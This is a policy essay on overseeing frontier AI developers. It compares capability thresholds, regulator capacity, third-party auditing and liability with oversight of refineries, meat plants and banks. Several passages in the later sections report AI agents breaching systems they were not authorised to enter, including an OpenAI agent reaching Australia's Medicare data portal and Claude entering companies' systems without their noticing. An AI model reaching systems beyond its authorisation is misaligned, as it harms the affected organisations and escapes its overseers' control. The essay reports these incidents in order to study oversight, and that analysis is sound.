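It is harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one, which can take only a single success. If a model fails all 30 attempts at a task that only a top specialist could do, its true success rate could still be almost 10% by the usual statistical standard. A determined team could try hundreds of times and might also find a better way to prompt the model than Anthropic's testers did.

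Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that its tests would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance. If models improve steadily, a developer can see a threshold approaching and prepare, as Anthropic did before Opus 4. But if one model suddenly becomes much better at designing experiments, tests that worked for earlier models may not measure that skill.

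Anthropic's finding may still be right, and no public evidence contradicts it. But outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer's judgment that a model remains below a threshold. The 2025 rule handled this better by requiring stronger safeguards unless Anthropic could show that a model was well below the threshold. OpenAI similarly acted on Astra before it was sure.

### Whether the thresholds made the difference

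OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds sometimes delayed or altered releases. It is much harder to tell whether the companies would have acted differently without thresholds, because there is no group of similar developers without policies to compare them with. Manufacturers that were required to plan, by contrast, could be compared with manufacturers in states that did not require planning.

The closest comparison is between how OpenAI and Anthropic handled cyber risk in 2026. OpenAI had a cyber threshold, while Anthropic's scaling policy no longer included one. Axios reports that both companies nevertheless gave some models to selected partners first and slowed the release of others. Customers, governments and the fear of lawsuits could have pushed either company to do this. OpenAI's threshold may have made it act sooner or made its decision easier to defend inside the company, but we can't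 tell from comparing only two companies, which had different models and different accidents.

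## Whether regulators can check what firms write

A fixed rule is easy to check. If the law says that every plant must cook its sausage to 71°C, an inspector with a thermometer can check a hundred plants the same way. If each plant writes its own limit, the inspector also has to judge whether the evidence for that limit fits the plant, and has to repeat that work at every plant.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) also expect broad principles to cost more to enforce than specific rules in AI regulation. They still recommend that regulators start mostly with principles, partly because they assume regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. If that assumption is wrong, they say, more detailed rules might be better.

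### What it takes to judge a plan

Inspections of American pipelines can fall far short of judging an operator's plan. According to a Transportation Research Board committee, state inspectors of local gas networks use an 11-page form with about 50 questions, most of which need only a yes or a no. One question is whether the operator has "demonstrated an understanding of its system". Federal auditors of long-distance gas pipelines use a 132-page manual, whose steps include interviewing staff, studying the operator's records and verifying that the operator has considered how one threat can make another worse. The rules for local networks are simpler, but the committee thinks the form is also short because some states could not carry out a more demanding audit.

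An operator with a weak plan could pass the short form by writing something under every heading. An AI developer could pass in the same way with a framework that covered all ten of California's subjects but set its thresholds far too high.

When Britain and Norway changed their offshore rules, they phased out inspectors who worked from checklists and brought in engineers who could argue with an operator about its safety case. Their governments paid for this, and their regulators had far fewer companies to oversee than American regulators do. But the public cannot read the safety cases, so outsiders have to trust the engineers' judgment.

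OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, tried something similar at oil refineries after the Texas City explosion. In 1994 guidance, OSHA had warned that full checks of a plant's safety programme took so much work that the agency would do only a "limited number", according to Chemical Processing's *Expect More Inspections*. In 2007 it began sending teams to refineries on a planned schedule. Team leaders needed experience in chemical safety and an advanced course, as EHS Today's *Refineries Facing Tighter OSHA Scrutiny* reports.

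Barab (2012), then a senior OSHA official, reported in *OSHA's Refinery & Chemical National Emphasis Programs* that each refinery inspection took about 1,000 hours, compared with 25 for an average OSHA inspection. Barab called compliance "highly uneven" and said refineries were too slow to act on the findings of their own hazard analyses and audits. Inspectors issued an average of 11.2 citations per refinery inspection. OSHA slides give an average of 2.3 for process safety inspections before 2007, though those also covered other kinds of plant.

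OSHA then designed a cheaper programme for other chemical plants. Inspectors asked a few detailed questions about selected parts of each plant, and the agency changed the questions from time to time. Inspections that found violations still produced an average of 8.4 citations. An AI regulator could copy this by choosing a few of a developer's claims each year, without notice, and thoroughly examining the evidence for them.

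### How many inspectors there are

OSHA cannot inspect every plant as closely as it inspected refineries. *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows* (Gaulin, 2026) reports that the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, counted 618 federal and 1,033 state inspectors in 2026 for 12 million workplaces. That is enough to inspect each workplace once every 191 years, according to Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz Practitioner Fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*.

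OSHA's process safety standard covered more than 25,000 facilities. If each inspection took 1,000 hours and each inspector worked 1,800 hours a year, all 1,651 inspectors would need more than eight years to visit every facility once, even if they did nothing else. The facilities have to redo their hazard analyses at least every five years. Most of the facilities are simpler than a refinery, but the inspectors also have millions of other workplaces to cover.

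The number of OSHA inspectors fell from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025, according to Labor Department inspector general figures reported by Mining Connection. OSHA carried out 20% fewer inspections over six months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024 (Sullivan and O'Brien, 2026, *Workplace Inspections by OSHA Dropped Over a Six-Month Period of 2025*). The agency has said it aims to fill 180 vacant inspector posts (Mondaq, *Fewer OSHA Inspections Causing Alarm*).

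The Chemical Safety Board, which investigated Texas City and Richmond, has a budget of about $14 million and fewer than 50 employees, according to Insurance Journal (2026). In May 2026 it began investigating a tank rupture that killed 11 people at a paper mill in Longview, Washington. At the time, only two of its five board seats were filled, and President Trump was trying for the sixth time to end its funding (Sherwood, 2026, *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*). The agency's *Budget Request FY 2027* is for $0. A House bill would give it $8 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats.

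The board investigates why an accident happened, while OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency mainly check whether a company broke a rule. This difference matters most where companies write their own plans, because a plant can follow a bad plan without breaking any rule. The White House nevertheless argues that the board duplicates the two agencies' work. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act creates a similar board for AI.

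Meat inspection has many more people. The Food Safety and Inspection Service had 7,643 field employees in September 2024, according to USDA, or roughly one for each plant it inspects. It has since lost staff, and NSAC's *USDA Staffing Crisis* (2025) warns that losing inspectors across the federal food agencies threatens food safety. Even before those losses, frequent inspection was not enough at Boar's Head. Inspectors there recorded 69 breaches in a year but did not recognise that the plant's whole system was failing.

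### The European Central Bank's review of banks' models

Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank (ECB) carried out what is probably the most thorough check of firms' own risk estimates in any industry, the *targeted review of internal models*. Teams of ECB staff, national supervisors and outside consultants went into banks to examine the data, the statistics and how each bank used its models.

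Supervisors completed 200 investigations at 65 banks and found more than 5,000 shortcomings. The ECB let the banks keep using their internal models but set deadlines for correcting the shortcomings, and in some cases it made a bank hold extra capital until it corrected them. For the models under review, risk-weighted assets, the figure on which capital requirements are based, rose by about 12%, or €275 billion. At the basic requirement of 8%, that means another €22 billion of capital.

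So a regulator can find and correct errors in firms' own estimates if it has enough skilled people and the power to reject a firm's model. The ECB could also apply one method to 65 banks and see whose estimates were out of line, which no single bank could do.

Supervisors had approved many of these models years before the review, so they had missed problems or let them through. Some of the 12% may reflect stricter standards rather than earlier understatement, and a higher estimate can still be too low. Reviews like this can also be slow. This one took five years, whereas Anthropic published nine versions of its scaling policy in less than three.

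### What AI regulators have

The public bodies that deal with frontier AI differ most in what they can demand from a developer.

| Body | What the law makes developers give it | Can it test a model without the developer's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | Documents and information on request; reports of serious incidents | Yes, and it can ask for source code |
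| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing | No |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports; summaries of the risks of using models internally | No |
| New York's new office, from January 2027 | A disclosure statement; incident reports; other reports it requests | No |

The AI Office has the strongest powers. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also worked on research funding, industrial policy and the rest of the AI Act. It can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, and a scientific panel can alert it to a danger.

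The British institute has more technical strength than legal power. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, many of them from AI companies and universities. It tests models before release, but only with developers' consent. The American centre also relies on voluntary agreements and has had much less money. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million to establish its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. A developer that disliked either body's findings could withhold its next model from testing, though it would probably have to explain why.

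California gave its reports to an agency best known for dealing with wildfires and earthquakes. The agency has started to hire specialists. According to Ziosi, they include Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report on SB 53. But competition for such people is strong. Ziosi also lists Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another co-author, who has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report and had proposed private certifiers for AI, and who has gone to OpenAI.

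The task is much more manageable than OSHA's because there are few developers. If a regulator inspected a dozen developers four times a year and spent 1,000 hours on each inspection, it would need about 27 full-time inspectors. Any large state could afford 27 salaries, even high ones. It is harder to find 27 people who can tell whether a developer got the best performance out of its model during a test, and who would rather work for the state than for the developer.

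### The first uses of these powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

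Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over such testing, citing the AI Act's exclusion of research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The Commission could reply that a company's duty to manage the risks of a model it sells covers how it tests that model. If the lawyers are right, the Commission, the world's strongest AI regulator, has no power over the stage at which the Hugging Face breach happened.

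The investigations would also start from what the companies themselves disclosed. They would test whether the Commission can establish what went wrong and make a developer fix it, but not whether it can discover a problem that a developer hasn't disclosed.

Australia had no duty to report in place when an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government heard about it in September, at least two months later. Deadlines like California's 15 days or New York's 72 hours might not have helped. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that notices late can also report late. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death, injury, catastrophic risk and loss of control, so a login with minor effects may not qualify. Any report would also have gone to California's government, with no guarantee that Australia's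 would see it.

### Auditors whom the developer pays

Private auditors could supply some of the skill that governments lack. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed four levels of audit assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the first level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, the auditor sees more confidential information and looks at the whole company. An auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, audits are better at detecting a developer's mistakes than at detecting dishonesty.

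An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want some checks to run continuously and others to follow a release or an incident. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could miss several models released between one audit and the next.

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay an auditor to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared these auditors' reports with independent measurements. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee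 from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which change mattered most. An AI auditor with a reputation to protect may also be more careful than a small audit firm in Gujarat. But the fix was cheap and would be easy to copy. A state could collect the audit fees, choose the auditor and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests.

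Brundage and colleagues recommend several similar protections. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, standard contracts would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a public-interest body would accredit auditors and could revoke their accreditation. They also recommend a waiting period for people moving between developers and auditors, in either direction. This would protect independence but keep some of the few qualified people out of jobs where they are needed. While the profession is this small, a waiting period of six months would probably be more workable than one of two years.

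### Fees, secondments, whistleblowers and incident reports

Regulators can also charge firms for inspections. Banks paid the ECB more than €500 million in supervision fees in 2021. A 0.1% fee on $10 billion of an AI developer's revenue would raise $10 million, as much as Congress set aside for the US AI Safety Institute in 2024.

Fees paid to a regulator do less damage to independence than a developer's payments to an auditor, as long as the law sets the fee and the company cannot choose its regulator. American banking shows the risk of letting companies choose. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched in 2007 to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress voted to abolish the office in 2010. Ball's competing certifiers would need safeguards against the same risk, since developers could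 choose among them.

A *secondment*, in which a company temporarily lends an employee to the regulator, brings in current knowledge quickly. But a researcher who expects to return to OpenAI next year is a poor choice to judge OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI's rivals would object to showing that researcher their safeguards. Secondments are safer for training the regulator's staff and designing tests than for deciding whether a particular developer has passed them.

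Whistleblowers can tell a regulator where to look. Employees at Chevron's Richmond refinery had warned about the corroding pipes for ten years, and an inspector who had heard from one of them would have known which pipe to check. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Vague frameworks weaken this check too, because an employee can more easily show that a company missed a deadline than that it broke a promise to test "regularly". Employees who own shares in the company may also lose money by speaking up.

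Incident reports have a similar weakness, because the regulator depends on the company to send them. The Labor Department's inspector general found that 59% of establishments failed to file their required injury data between 2016 and 2020, as Barab (2026) recounts, and OSHA could not tell which ones had to file. An AI regulator can easily list the dozen or so developers that must report, but it may have no way to know that an incident has happened. Two of the companies whose systems Claude entered had noticed nothing. If developers had to keep complete logs of what agents do, and inspectors could sample those logs, it would be riskier for a developer to leave something out of a report.

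### Whether weak regulators are a reason to rely on liability

Defenders of liability can argue that if the state cannot judge a developer's threshold, it may do better to let the developer choose one and make it pay for any harm. Under strict liability, nobody has to decide in advance whether "meaningful help" was the right limit. Once someone has sued, a court can also order a developer to hand over its internal test results, which California's Office of Emergency Services cannot do.

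Courts have no more AI expertise than regulators do. A judge in a negligence case must assess the same tests and safeguards as an inspector, but years later and with experts hired by each side. Strict liability removes the need for that assessment, but if the developer did not keep logs, the court may be unable to tell whether its model caused the harm. Liability can even make a regulator's work harder, since it gives firms a reason to write vaguer plans.

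Weak regulatory capacity is at least as good an argument for simple public rules. A regulator with ten employees could not assess a developer's full safety case, but it could check whether a model had completed the 32-step network attack, and whether the developer had kept its logs and tested on the required date. Schuett and colleagues expect AI regulation to move towards such rules over time and urge governments to build up their staff in the meantime. A government that does not do so has more reason to adopt simple rules early, even though some will be crude and need replacing.
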